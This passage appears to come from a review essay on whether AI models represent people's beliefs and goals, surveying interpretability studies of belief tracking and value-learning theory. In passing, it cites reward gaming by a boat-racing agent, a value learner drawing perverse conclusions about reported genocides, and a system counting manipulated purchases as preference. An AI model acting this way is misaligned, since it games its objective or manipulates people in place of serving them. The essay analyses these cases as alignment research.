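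*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. On a global measure of similarity, models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models only 0.612, so training had made them less alike. Some of the higher figure may be the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe. The study also found that similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on problems the models got wrong. Two models might therefore encode a story about Dana in similar ways and still work out her next move differently.

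Even strong convergence between models would not show at what level of abstraction they represent people. Two models could place stories about misplaced objects close together because both represent false beliefs, or because both recognise a familiar kind of story. The models also learn from overlapping collections of human photographs and writing, so they could agree without either having found the best way to describe people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related criticism that similar representations do not establish a single underlying reality and may partly reflect spurious correlations. Most tests of convergence also use static images and text. Predicting the effects of actions is closer to what a model of Dana has to do, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in models that do this as largely unexplored.

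*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to brains, arguing that if models and brains both approach the same representation of reality, then larger models and models trained on more kinds of data should match brain activity better. A match would be evidence that a model organises what it reads somewhat as a human reader does, but it would not show whether the model represents the people it reads about in terms of their neurons or their beliefs.

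### Building in mental states

Some engineers build the psychological level into their models by adding mental variables by hand instead of waiting for them to emerge. *Large Emotional World Model* (2025) describes a system that first predicts an emotion, then uses it to predict the next state of the world. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) adds "mental inertia", which carries earlier mental states forward into the present one. *SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps several hypotheses about each participant's circumstances, information and state of mind. The system predicts how the others would respond to each action it might take, then reweights the hypotheses after observing what they do.

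If explicit mental variables improve prediction, that is evidence they capture something useful. Fei and Zhao tested this with 448 short stories in text, pictures or video. In one, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she is looking away. Eight language models had to choose a character's most likely next action from six options. Fei and Zhao compared the models' direct answers with a procedure called MENTIS. In MENTIS, the model writes out the physical scene and everyone's mental state, works out what the character can observe, and simulates the result of each action. A fixed rule then picks one.

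| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Reasoning in words first | 74.6 |
| Six rounds of reasoning and a majority vote | 77.9 |
| Full MENTIS procedure | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without the physical scene | 71.4 |
| Humans | 98.5 |

Removing the mental states lowered the score by about 12 points, and removing the physical scene lowered it more. This makes sense for false beliefs, since what the woman believes about her mug depends on where she was looking when it moved. The whole procedure scored 28.0 points higher than direct answers with the older GPT-4.1, but 21.1 points higher with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The stronger model may already do more of the procedure without instructions, although it also had less room to improve.

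MENTIS involves no training, so these gains show that existing models do better when they write mental states down, but not which variables the models use when they answer directly. The people who prepared the stories supplied the correct answers, and they presumably think of characters in terms of beliefs and goals. A procedure that reasons in the same terms could match their answers better than it would match what real people do.

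Few studies test whether a model can predict how a real person will respond to an action chosen by a system or experimenter. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) audited 113 works on models that predict other agents and found only two whose main evaluation did this, one on a teaching game and the other on people's trust in a robot. None of the 25 works on language models included such a test. Recorded conversations are a poor substitute, because people may make concessions when they already expect a deal. A model could therefore learn that agreement follows concessions without learning whether conceding makes agreement more likely. Jiang and Wang caution that their sample does not represent the whole field.

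In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network with separate variables for beliefs and desires. The training data showed simulated pedestrians walking towards one of 24 places, some of which they wrongly believed were closed. The network estimated each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from past walks, then predicted the destination from those estimates and the current path. A comparison network had the same training on beliefs and desires but could predict the destination without using them.

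The network with explicit variables was right 51.9 per cent of the time, against 43.6 per cent for the other, when both were given the whole path and tested on combinations of false beliefs absent from their training data. The researchers could also change its predictions by editing those variables. Replacing a walker's estimated preferences with a desire for another category of place shifted the predictions towards that category, and marking the likely destination as closed in the walker's beliefs lowered that destination's predicted probability.

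However, removing the belief variable changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on the standard tests, while removing desires reduced it substantially. Doering and colleagues needed the true mental states as training labels. A separate belief variable added almost nothing to prediction even though the simulated walkers were designed to act on beliefs and desires, which suits the intentional level.

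One reason may be that the network was poor at detecting false beliefs. Another may be that the forecast for a walker who never visits a café is the same whether she thinks it is closed or dislikes coffee. A belief variable is worth including when beliefs differ from facts often enough to matter and the model can tell from the data when they differ. If Dana's flatmate secretly moved the biscuits once a year and Dana found out that evening, a model could use the biscuits' real location in place of her belief and be wrong about one evening in 365. Tracking her belief separately would reduce its prediction loss by at most about ten bits a year.

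## What language models contain when they track beliefs

Doering and colleagues built a variable for belief into the network they trained. Language models have no such built-in variable, so researchers have to search their activations for something with the same function. They mostly use short stories in which a character misses an event, and they alter the model's activations to see whether its answers change.

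### Reading beliefs from attention heads

In an early study, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of belief in Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They then tried to tell from the model's activations whether Noor would believe the statement, and whether a reader who knows everything would.

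They trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information from one word of a text to another. Probes on many heads could predict what the all-knowing reader would say. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with more than 80 per cent accuracy. If Noor saw the swap, she accepts the statement about almond milk and rejects the one about oat milk, and if she missed it, she does the opposite. A head can therefore match her view only by combining the statement with what she saw, and detecting the words "does not see" is not enough.

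Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by pushing the heads' activations in various directions while it answered questions. Random directions had almost no effect, and neither did the direction for "true according to the character". The most effective direction stood for "true according to the character but false in fact". It raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33 to 66 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 95 to 85 per cent. In DeepSeek-7B, the same method raised false-belief accuracy from 47 to 74 per cent, yet the share of stories in which DeepSeek got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. The intervention therefore seems mainly to have made the outdated answer more likely, whether or not the character had seen the change.

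### How a model links Bob, the jar and the beer

Steering shows that some activations matter, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps, mainly in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the jar contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains.

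The model first numbers things in order of appearance. Its activations mark Bob as the first character, the jar as the first object and beer as the first drink. It then copies "first character" and "first object" to the word "beer", where "first drink" is also stored, which links the three. When the question mentions Bob and the jar, the model copies their numbers to the last position in the prompt. From there, attention heads find the drink in the story with matching numbers and retrieve "first drink". A second retrieval uses "first drink" to get the word "beer". Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback and compare it to a computer program following a pointer to an address in memory.

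| Layers of Llama-3-70B | What the activations carry |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | The words for characters and objects carry their order numbers |
| 33–38 | Each drink word carries its own number and those of its character and object |
| 34–52 | The last position in the prompt carries the number of the correct drink |
| 52–56 | The model looks back and exchanges the number for the word |
| After 56 | The last position carries the drink itself |

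One experiment gives evidence for the numbers. In the original story, the answer to a question about Carla and the cup is "coffee". In a second story, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers copied the activation at the last position from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the copied activation represented "the first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer.

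When a story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model forms a marker for this relation. The marker stays in that sentence until about layer 23 and affects the words of the question after layer 31. When the researchers copied activations from a story with observation into one without it, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen. Because each story had only two characters, they could not establish exactly what the marker retrieves.

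A lookback is a much fuller explanation than a successful probe. But in these stories Bob either knows what is in a container or has no idea. He is never wrong, so the model can answer the basic questions by looking up who filled what. The case for a separate belief variable is stronger when a belief conflicts with the facts.

### Separating belief from reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied conflicts between belief and reality. In their simplest example, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is red. They searched for a small set of directions in the activations that changes the answer as intended when swapped between two prompts, and found two such sets with different functions.

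One set, at the word for the colour, stores the colour. Directions trained to change answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, with an effect 87 to 95 per cent as large in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. This is evidence against Steele and colleagues' expectation that the set might also mark the colour as Anna's belief. The other set, at the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router, selects which colour the model gives as its answer.

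To check that the router did not simply carry a colour, the researchers used its activation from a sentence about a different object in a different colour. The model never named that colour, and every time it switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was. The researchers also removed the router for belief from the activations of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, and accuracy on belief questions fell from 96 per cent to zero. Removing a separate router for reality reduced accuracy on questions about the real colour from 100 to 2 per cent.

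The same study shows how a probe can mislead. In one model, a probe at the colour word classified perfectly whether the colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality, but the directions that stored the colour did not separate the two.

Anna's belief is easy to track because the text states it. In other stories, two people paint a cup different colours and Carol sees only one of them do it, so the model has to infer what she believes. Swapping the painter she saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 99 per cent of cases. Directions trained on stated beliefs also controlled most of the answers about inferred ones, which suggests that the model stores both kinds of belief in the same place. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed the cup task or relied on which painter came last, while three with 7 billion solved it.

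### Paintings, photographs and Python

A cup can be red in reality and blue in a painting, a dream or last year's photographs, so a model needs to keep these contexts separate from the present facts. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether a model uses the same router for all of them. They trained directions to control the model's answer for one kind of context, such as a hypothetical situation, then applied them unchanged to beliefs, fictions and memories. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the original kind of context, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. They had decided beforehand that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism.

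Belief differed from the other contexts no more than they differed from one another. Paintings stood out more, because directions trained on them transferred less well. The result fits the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's theory that phrases such as "in the painting" and "Anna believes" all open a partial scene for the listener to fill in. Formal theories of meaning treat belief separately, partly because swapping two names for the same thing can make a belief report false. For example, Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, but not that Clark Kent can. Steele and colleagues did not test such swaps, and they limit their conclusion to the format that models use. Their sentences also stated every belief outright. Qwen2.5-3B is one of the small models that could not reliably infer a belief from what a character saw, so a shared router in that model is little evidence of how larger models infer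 beliefs.

Sahin and colleagues tested inferred beliefs, mostly in Qwen2.5-14B. In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. The model has to predict where Alice would go to find it. In a second version, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the model has to identify where the photo shows it. The third version is a short Python program, in which "b = a.copy()" makes a copy of a list that keeps its old contents when "a" changes, whereas "b = a" only gives the same list a second name.

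The researchers replaced the output of each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, one at a time, with its output on a matched prompt. Heads around layers 29 to 35 had the largest effect when the two prompts differed in whether the belief was out of date, and heads in layers 36 to 46 had the largest effect when the prompts differed only in the answer. The model therefore seems to detect that a record no longer matches the world, then retrieve the old or the new value.

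The heads that detect the mismatch were similar in all three tasks. Their effects correlated at 0.76 between the belief and photograph tasks, 0.87 between the belief and code tasks, and 0.85 between the photograph and code tasks. Within the belief task, heads' effects on detecting a mismatch and on retrieving the answer correlated at only 0.21.

Sahin and colleagues then shifted the activations of 22 heads that detect false beliefs along the average difference between out-of-date and up-to-date prompts, calculated separately for each task. The table gives the effect on the answer as a percentage of the effect of a task's own direction.

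| Task the model was answering | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

A direction calculated from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than one calculated from beliefs did. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker, particularly between code and photographs, so the tasks share part of a mechanism but do not use identical signals. Removing the mismatch signal from false-belief prompts made the later heads attend more to the truck's current location than to its old one, which supports the two-step account.

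Sahin and colleagues tested two models on three story templates, and each story contained only one change for the character to miss. They caution that a model could still be following an abstract template for such stories, and that failing to find heads devoted to belief does not prove that there are none.

### Heads that look specific to belief

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that did find attention heads with separate roles for beliefs and facts. A system of AI agents designed and ran the experiments, mainly on Pythia-1B, whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. In one example, the prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The model then has to answer either where James thinks the final is or where it really is, which is New Jersey.

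Switching off one head in layer 4 cut accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86 to 34 per cent, while accuracy on questions about the facts remained at 71 per cent. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78 to 21 per cent and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100 per cent. Neither change much reduced the model's general ability to predict text. The ability to report a stated belief was strong by step 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The ability to give the facts despite somebody's false belief developed later and more slowly. As each ability improved, switching off its heads harmed it more.

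These heads may have less to do with belief than their name suggests. The words "Los Angeles" are in the prompt, so a model can answer the question about James by copying them. A head that copies a recently mentioned place would look like a belief head in this test. Copying would also explain why the ability appears so early, and why answers about beliefs became perfect without the heads that favour the facts. Asking about a misprinted poster that gives Los Angeles as the venue would help distinguish copying from tracking beliefs, as photographs did for Sahin and colleagues.

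### How much ordinary text teaches

A model cannot work out what a character believes by copying from a story that mentions two locations equally often and never states the belief. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used such stories in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* to test how much a model can learn about beliefs from patterns in language. They gave 41 open-weight models 192 passages in which one character moves an object and another either sees the move or does not. They also varied which location each passage mentioned first and which it mentioned last.

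Only 14 of the models, or 34 per cent, reliably changed their predictions according to what the character had seen. Average accuracy was 56.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The best models reached 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher with each tenfold increase in parameters, while the amount of training text and extra training to follow instructions had no clear effect.

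Trott and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers from the models' answers. Whether the character had seen the move still helped predict what people would say after they accounted for a model's answers. They conclude that the language statistics these models learned explain some but not all of people's sensitivity to beliefs. The share explained is best read as a minimum, because a better learner might get more from the same text. The largest models had about 32 billion parameters and had to complete a sentence without any reasoning.

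### What shared machinery shows

Psychologists have also long compared how people reason about false beliefs and outdated photographs. The right temporoparietal junction, a region of the brain, responds more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to closely matched stories about photographs or maps. Many researchers take this as evidence that people have dedicated machinery for thinking about minds, although some dispute it. Sahin and colleagues did not find equivalent machinery in Qwen2.5-14B.

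A general-purpose mechanism can still carry information about a particular person's belief, just as a spreadsheet's lookup function can retrieve a salary even though it also retrieves train times. In Llama-3-70B, the entry for beer is tied to Bob as well as to the jar, so the model can give different answers about Bob and Carla. The working test for the intentional level depends on a variable's content and effects, not on what else its circuitry does.

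One would also expect a learner with limited capacity to share heads. Stories, news reports and computer programs all contain records that go out of date. A network that has learned to keep old values separate from new ones in any of these can save capacity by using the same heads to track beliefs. One would expect this sharing whether or not the network also had a richer model of agents.

But shared machinery does weaken the argument that success on false-belief stories shows that a language model represents people as agents. A photograph's content can be out of date, but a photograph doesn't want or do anything. In the story about the truck, Alice always wants tacos, so the model only has to track where the truck was when she last saw it. The model could treat her as a camera that takes pictures whenever she is present and still answer every question correctly.

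The camera model would also do well on Dana and her biscuits if all that mattered was whether she saw them move. It would fail if she noticed crumbs beside the drawer and worked out that her flatmate had moved them, or if he told her about the drawer but had played the same trick on her twice before. The model does not account for people drawing conclusions from evidence or doubting what they hear. Sahin and colleagues mention a related case that they have not tested, in which a character sees an object move and later hears, wrongly, that it is back where it was.

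The research therefore supports the claim that some models store what a character believes, tie it to that character, and use it to answer questions about short stories. It gives much less reason to think that they have a separate body of knowledge about how agents work. The human brain region doesn't settle whether people have one either, since somebody could reason well about beliefs using only general memory and logic. The test for the intentional level is whether the model combines the character's belief with a goal to predict an action.

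### From belief to action

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested one part of this combination in *SimpleToM*. In one story, Mary picks up a can of crisps with mould inside at a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. Most models reliably said that she did not know. But GPT-4o predicted the action correctly in only 49.5 per cent of stories, about the same as guessing, and judged the action correctly in 15.3 per cent. With help such as a reminder of its earlier answer and a prompt to reason about mental states, these scores rose to 93.5 and 94.7 per cent.

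Older models already showed the gap. Zhu and colleagues reported the following scores on false-belief stories with two possible answers per question.

| Model | States the false belief (%) | Predicts the resulting action (%) | Infers the belief from an action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 19 | 45 |
| Claude 2 | 75 | 36 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 98 | 81 | 53 |

GPT-3.5 did far worse than guessing when it predicted actions, because it usually chose the action that would make sense given the real facts. GPT-4 closed most of this gap, but it was still close to guessing when it had to infer a false belief from an action. A model with general variables for belief and goal should be able to make that inference.

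A model that correctly states a person's belief but mispredicts their action might have no rule connecting the two, or it might have the rule but not use the belief unless the prompt draws attention to it. The effect of the reminders in *SimpleToM* favours the second explanation, since a reminder should not help much if the rule is missing. This evidence isn't decisive, because "Mary does not know about the mould" may also make "she pays" more likely by simple association.

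Wording could also account for some of the gap. Trott and colleagues found that both models and people were more likely to choose the book's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". People often say "John thinks" when John may be wrong, so the word suggests a false belief. The effect was about as large in people as in the average model. It's unlikely to explain a difference as large as GPT-3.5's, but a test that compares the two kinds of question should allow for it.

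There is some direct evidence that representations of belief affect predictions of action. Zhu and colleagues found directions using belief questions, and when they applied these to action questions, accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 30 to 40 per cent for Mistral and from 48 to 57 per cent for DeepSeek. Sahin and colleagues asked a model where Alice would go, rather than where she thought the truck was, and changed its answer by altering a few attention heads.

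However, what a model reports can differ from what it uses. In the study of paintings and other contexts, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, while red and brown ones go to Ben. They found some directions that always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who received the object. Other directions always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour in only 32 per cent of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where the directions that changed the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time.

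The sorting rule result matters for experiments on belief, even though the rule has nothing to do with anyone's motives. After a researcher patches an activation, the model might say that Dana thinks the biscuits are in the drawer but still predict that she will go to the cupboard, so both answers need checking. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments on belief and reality measured only the colour the model named and did not test whether it could predict an action from a belief.

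The gap has narrowed in newer models but may not have closed. Even GPT-5.6 Sol predicted characters' actions better when it first wrote down the scene and everyone's mental states, following Fei and Zhao's procedure, though the gain did not come from the mental states alone.

### Do models represent other people's goals?

There is much less evidence on goals than on beliefs. In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) looked for beliefs, desires and intentions in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using conversations in which two people bargain over food, water and firewood. They gave a conversation to one copy of a model, inserted its activations from a chosen layer into a second copy, and asked the second copy, for example, how much each person wanted each item.

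With activations from the early layers of Llama-3-8B, the second copy identified a person's desires correctly up to 41 per cent of the time. With activations from layer 24, it was right only 2 per cent of the time for one person and 8 per cent for the other. Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers. A simpler explanation is that the second copy may have worked out the desires itself from the conversation, since early activations are still close to its words. Activations from layer 0, the first layer compared, already gave 37 and 35 per cent for the two people, although the first copy had done almost no processing by then. The method shows that the information is available in the early layers, but not that the model has a variable for what each person wants.

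Li and colleagues also illustrate a gap between inferring a goal and acting on it. In their example, a model correctly identifies that its negotiating partner wants firewood, but offers water when instructed only to continue the negotiation. It makes a sensible offer when prompted to consider the partner's state of mind. This resembles the result from *SimpleToM*, except that here the model has to choose its own action rather than predict someone else's.

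None of these studies changes a character's goal inside the model while keeping the belief the same. In terms of the four cases for Dana, the false-belief experiments vary whether she knows about the drawer, but she always wants biscuits. A model could pass them all with a variable for where she last saw the biscuits and a fixed assumption that she will go and get them. Zhu and colleagues found a hint that belief and desire may not be fully separate in the model. The words that most influenced the directions they had identified for belief included words about what the character wanted as well as what the character saw. The directions may mix belief with desire, or a character's aims may only help the model work out which facts matter.

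Muchovej and colleagues varied both beliefs and desires in their experiments, and GPT-4o often gave different answers to equivalent problems. This behaviour, together with its poor predictions in *SimpleToM*, suggests that GPT-4o had information about people's beliefs and desires but did not combine it consistently.

### Larger models and longer stories

Most experiments on the internals of models studied models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and used stories of a few sentences. Prakash and colleagues also examined Llama-3.1-405B, but the companies that make the strongest current models do not let outside researchers see the models' activations. Outsiders therefore know about belief tracking in those models almost entirely from the models' answers.

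Larger models do better on short stories. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on the task in which Carol sees one of two painters. Several large models reported every colour correctly when Steele and colleagues gave them up to eight objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. When the models had to work out the colours in the painting from a rule, the larger ones scored between 90 and 100 per cent, while Llama-8B scored 31 per cent.

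Longer and more tangled stories are harder for language models. As Sahin and colleagues recount, Sclar and colleagues (2025) generated stories in which characters enter and leave rooms, move objects and tell one another things. On stories chosen because models did badly on them, GPT-4o scored 9 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored zero. This selection makes the scores much lower than typical performance, and people sometimes fail on altered stories too. Still, Llama-3.1-70B is closely related to the model in which Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks, so a mechanism that works reliably on stories like Bob and Carla's may not be enough when the story is more complicated. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B both date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

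We have some reason to expect lookbacks in stronger models. A transformer language model of any size reads a story before it sees the question, so it benefits from storing facts with labels that can match many possible questions. But a larger model might add machinery specifically for beliefs, which studying small models would not reveal. The system described by Wang and colleagues improved Pythia models' answers about beliefs and facts by strengthening the relevant heads, but the gain shrank from 15.3 percentage points in a model with 410 million parameters to 3.5 in one with 2.8 billion. The larger model may have made fewer mistakes to correct, or it may have spread the work over more heads.

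Many of the strongest models write out their reasoning before they answer. If such a model writes "Dana doesn't know about the drawer" and then predicts that she will open the cupboard, its representation of her belief is partly in that text. An experiment that alters one activation at the end of the prompt would miss this, because the model has not yet written the sentence. Researchers would also have to edit the sentence and see whether the prediction changes.

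## What each level implies for learning human values

A model that predicts people well may hold a lot of information about what they want without helping them get it. Value learning is the attempt to teach an AI system human values using data about people. Engineers are interested in it because values are hard to write down. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a boat-racing game in which an AI agent got a high score by crashing round in circles and never finished the course.

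The best-known method for learning human values is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward function, which assigns a number to each action or outcome, and the system learns behaviour that produces a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. If Dana walks past a cake to reach the biscuits, a function that assigns a higher reward to biscuits than to cake would explain the choice.

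Usually several reward functions fit the same behaviour. Dana may go to the kitchen for biscuits or for a break from her desk. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that this ambiguity doesn't matter much for imitating her, but does matter for finding out what she wants. Watching her in other circumstances, such as when the cupboard is empty, can reduce the ambiguity.

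The method also needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how people's rewards lead to their actions. Most versions assume that people usually choose the best action and sometimes err at random. Skalse and Abate point out that the true relationship is far more complicated, and that a full account of it would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. How much a world model that predicts people accurately would help to provide that account depends on the level at which it represents them.

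### A simulation with no pointer

A mechanistic model of Dana has no variable for what she wants. Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* that a molecule-by-molecule simulation would still contain her values, in the same way her body does. But it lacks a pointer, a specification of which part or pattern of the simulation her values are. More accurate prediction would not supply one, since the simulation could already predict everything she does. The same is true of a model that uses unfamiliar variables.

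Engineers could run the simulation in thousands of imaginary kitchens and record what Dana does in each. They would then have a complete description of her behaviour, but would still have to infer her values from it. They could also examine her simulated brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of a brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not, unless one also had a function, equivalent to the pointer, that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

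In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that people's values are about things they infer, not things they see, so learning those values takes more than finding the right place in a brain. Dana wants her flatmate to be happy, not just to look happy. Her flatmate's happiness is a variable in Dana's model of the world, so an AI system meant to help her has to find what that variable corresponds to in its own model. Sometimes it corresponds to nothing, as when Dana leaves out a biscuit for a ghost and wants the ghost to be content. A system whose model correctly contains no ghosts cannot satisfy her wish as she understands it. The system could adopt her model instead, but then it would make the same mistakes she does.

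In Wentworth's example of how this could go wrong, an AI system asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They give low ranks to worlds in which mass graves appear in the news but don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

People's choices also reveal nothing about how much they value things they cannot affect, and this would be true even if they were perfectly rational. Dana may care about the happiness of strangers she will never meet, but none of her actions depends on it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalisation problem" for the task of predicting the rest of a person's values from the limited sample their actions provide.

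### Three explanations of the same evening

A model at the psychological level has variables for Dana's habits, moods and cravings, which are easier to interpret than molecules. But all of them affect what she does, so to learn her values we still have to distinguish the variables that are part of her values from the biases that get in the way. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we cannot do this from her behaviour alone.

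They describe a person with two components. One is a reward function *R*. The other is a planner *p*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. All the person's rationality and all their biases are in the planner. A planner and a reward fit the person if

*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the AI system already has the complete human policy π. They then show that every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π. They prove this by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π.

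Suppose Dana always goes where she thinks the biscuits are. At least three explanations fit everything she does, but they imply very different ways to help her.

| Planner | Reward | What would help Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: always picks the best action | +1 for getting biscuits | Bringing her biscuits |
| Anti-rational: always picks the worst action | −1 for getting biscuits | Keeping biscuits away from her |
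| Fixed habit: follows a list of what to do in each situation | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |

All three versions can account for the evenings when Dana is tired and walks to the empty cupboard. The rational version can add a reward for opening the cupboard when tired, the anti-rational version can add a matching penalty, and the habit version can add another line to its list. At the extreme, the rational version gives a reward of 1 to whatever Dana does, so she never makes a mistake. The matching anti-rational version implies that she always makes the worst possible choice.

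Watching Dana in more kitchens would not help, because the three explanations predict the same behaviour in every kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show how bad the consequences could be. Whatever an AI system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst loss possible under any reward function. Since every reward function fits Dana's behaviour with some planner, the system can't rule that one out by watching her.

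### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work for learning human values. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so shorter programs count as simpler.

Suppose the shortest program for Dana's complete policy takes 1,000,000 bits. Any planner and reward that fit her can be turned into a program for her policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than 1,000,000 bits. The fixed habit comes close to this minimum because it consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward, which might take 50 bits. Suppose a sensible account of Dana's values and biases takes 1,000,100 bits. A learner that halves its initial weight for every extra bit would give that account about a thousand-trillionth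 of the weight it gives the habit. Considering running time as well as length does not remove the problem.

The anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one, because they differ by only two minus signs. They also make the same predictions. In the standard formula for imperfect choice, an action's probability is proportional to exp(β × *U*), where β is the person's reliability and *U* is the action's value. Changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same.

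This argument does not undermine simplicity everywhere. In physics, adding pairs of minus signs to the laws leaves the predictions unchanged, so physicists can use either version. Value learning, however, takes the reward out of the pair and pursues it with a different planner, one that makes fewer mistakes than Dana, so it matters a great deal whether the reward has the right sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible account of Dana takes more bits than the fixed habit. They note that the amount people will pay for goods shifts after they think about the last digits of their social security number, and that this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account has to include the strength of each such bias. It also has to include a standard for what is rational, and judgements about that vary between cultures and even for one person from one occasion to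 the next.

A critic could reply that evolution may have built people with something like goals and a flawed planner. If so, the shortest program for Dana's policy would probably contain both, and a sensible account would need hardly any extra bits. This seems possible, and it would weaken the case for the fixed habit, but it would not rule out the anti-rational version.

### Adding a normative assumption

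People judge each other's motives and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that nobody could deduce from behaviour alone. They compare this to David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

Such an assumption can be very simple. Assuming that β is positive, so that people tend towards what they want, rules out the anti-rational Dana. If we assume that an action someone regrets was probably a mistake, Dana's walk to the empty cupboard counts as an error if she groans when she gets there. But someone who eats a whole packet of biscuits and regrets it the next morning may have enjoyed every one, and this assumption does not settle whether her enjoyment or her regret better reflects what she wants.

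Normative assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they really like the products. People's rewards may have changed, or the adverts may have overridden rewards that stayed the same. Both explanations fit the same sales figures, so a system trained to satisfy customers needs a normative assumption to avoid counting the second kind of sale as a success.

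### What people say about their mistakes

A learned world model can draw on what people say as well as how they move. In text, people explain themselves, apologise and complain about their habits. If Dana opens the cupboard and says "I forgot you'd moved them", her words make it implausible that she wanted to see an empty shelf.

Formally, this changes nothing, because speaking is also behaviour. The anti-rational Dana says the same words, and the theorem applies to them as well as to her steps. Her words are evidence of a mistake only if we also assume that people are usually sincere and right about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against relying on self-assessment alone, because people's answers about their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

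A system that has read millions of descriptions of mistakes probably has a concept of a mistake that is close to the ordinary one. Engineers could then instruct it to treat as mistakes what people, on reflection, call mistakes. They would still have to choose that normative assumption, but they would not have to write out every human bias. This is an advantage of a model with psychological or intentional variables, since the same instruction would be extremely long if written in terms of molecules.

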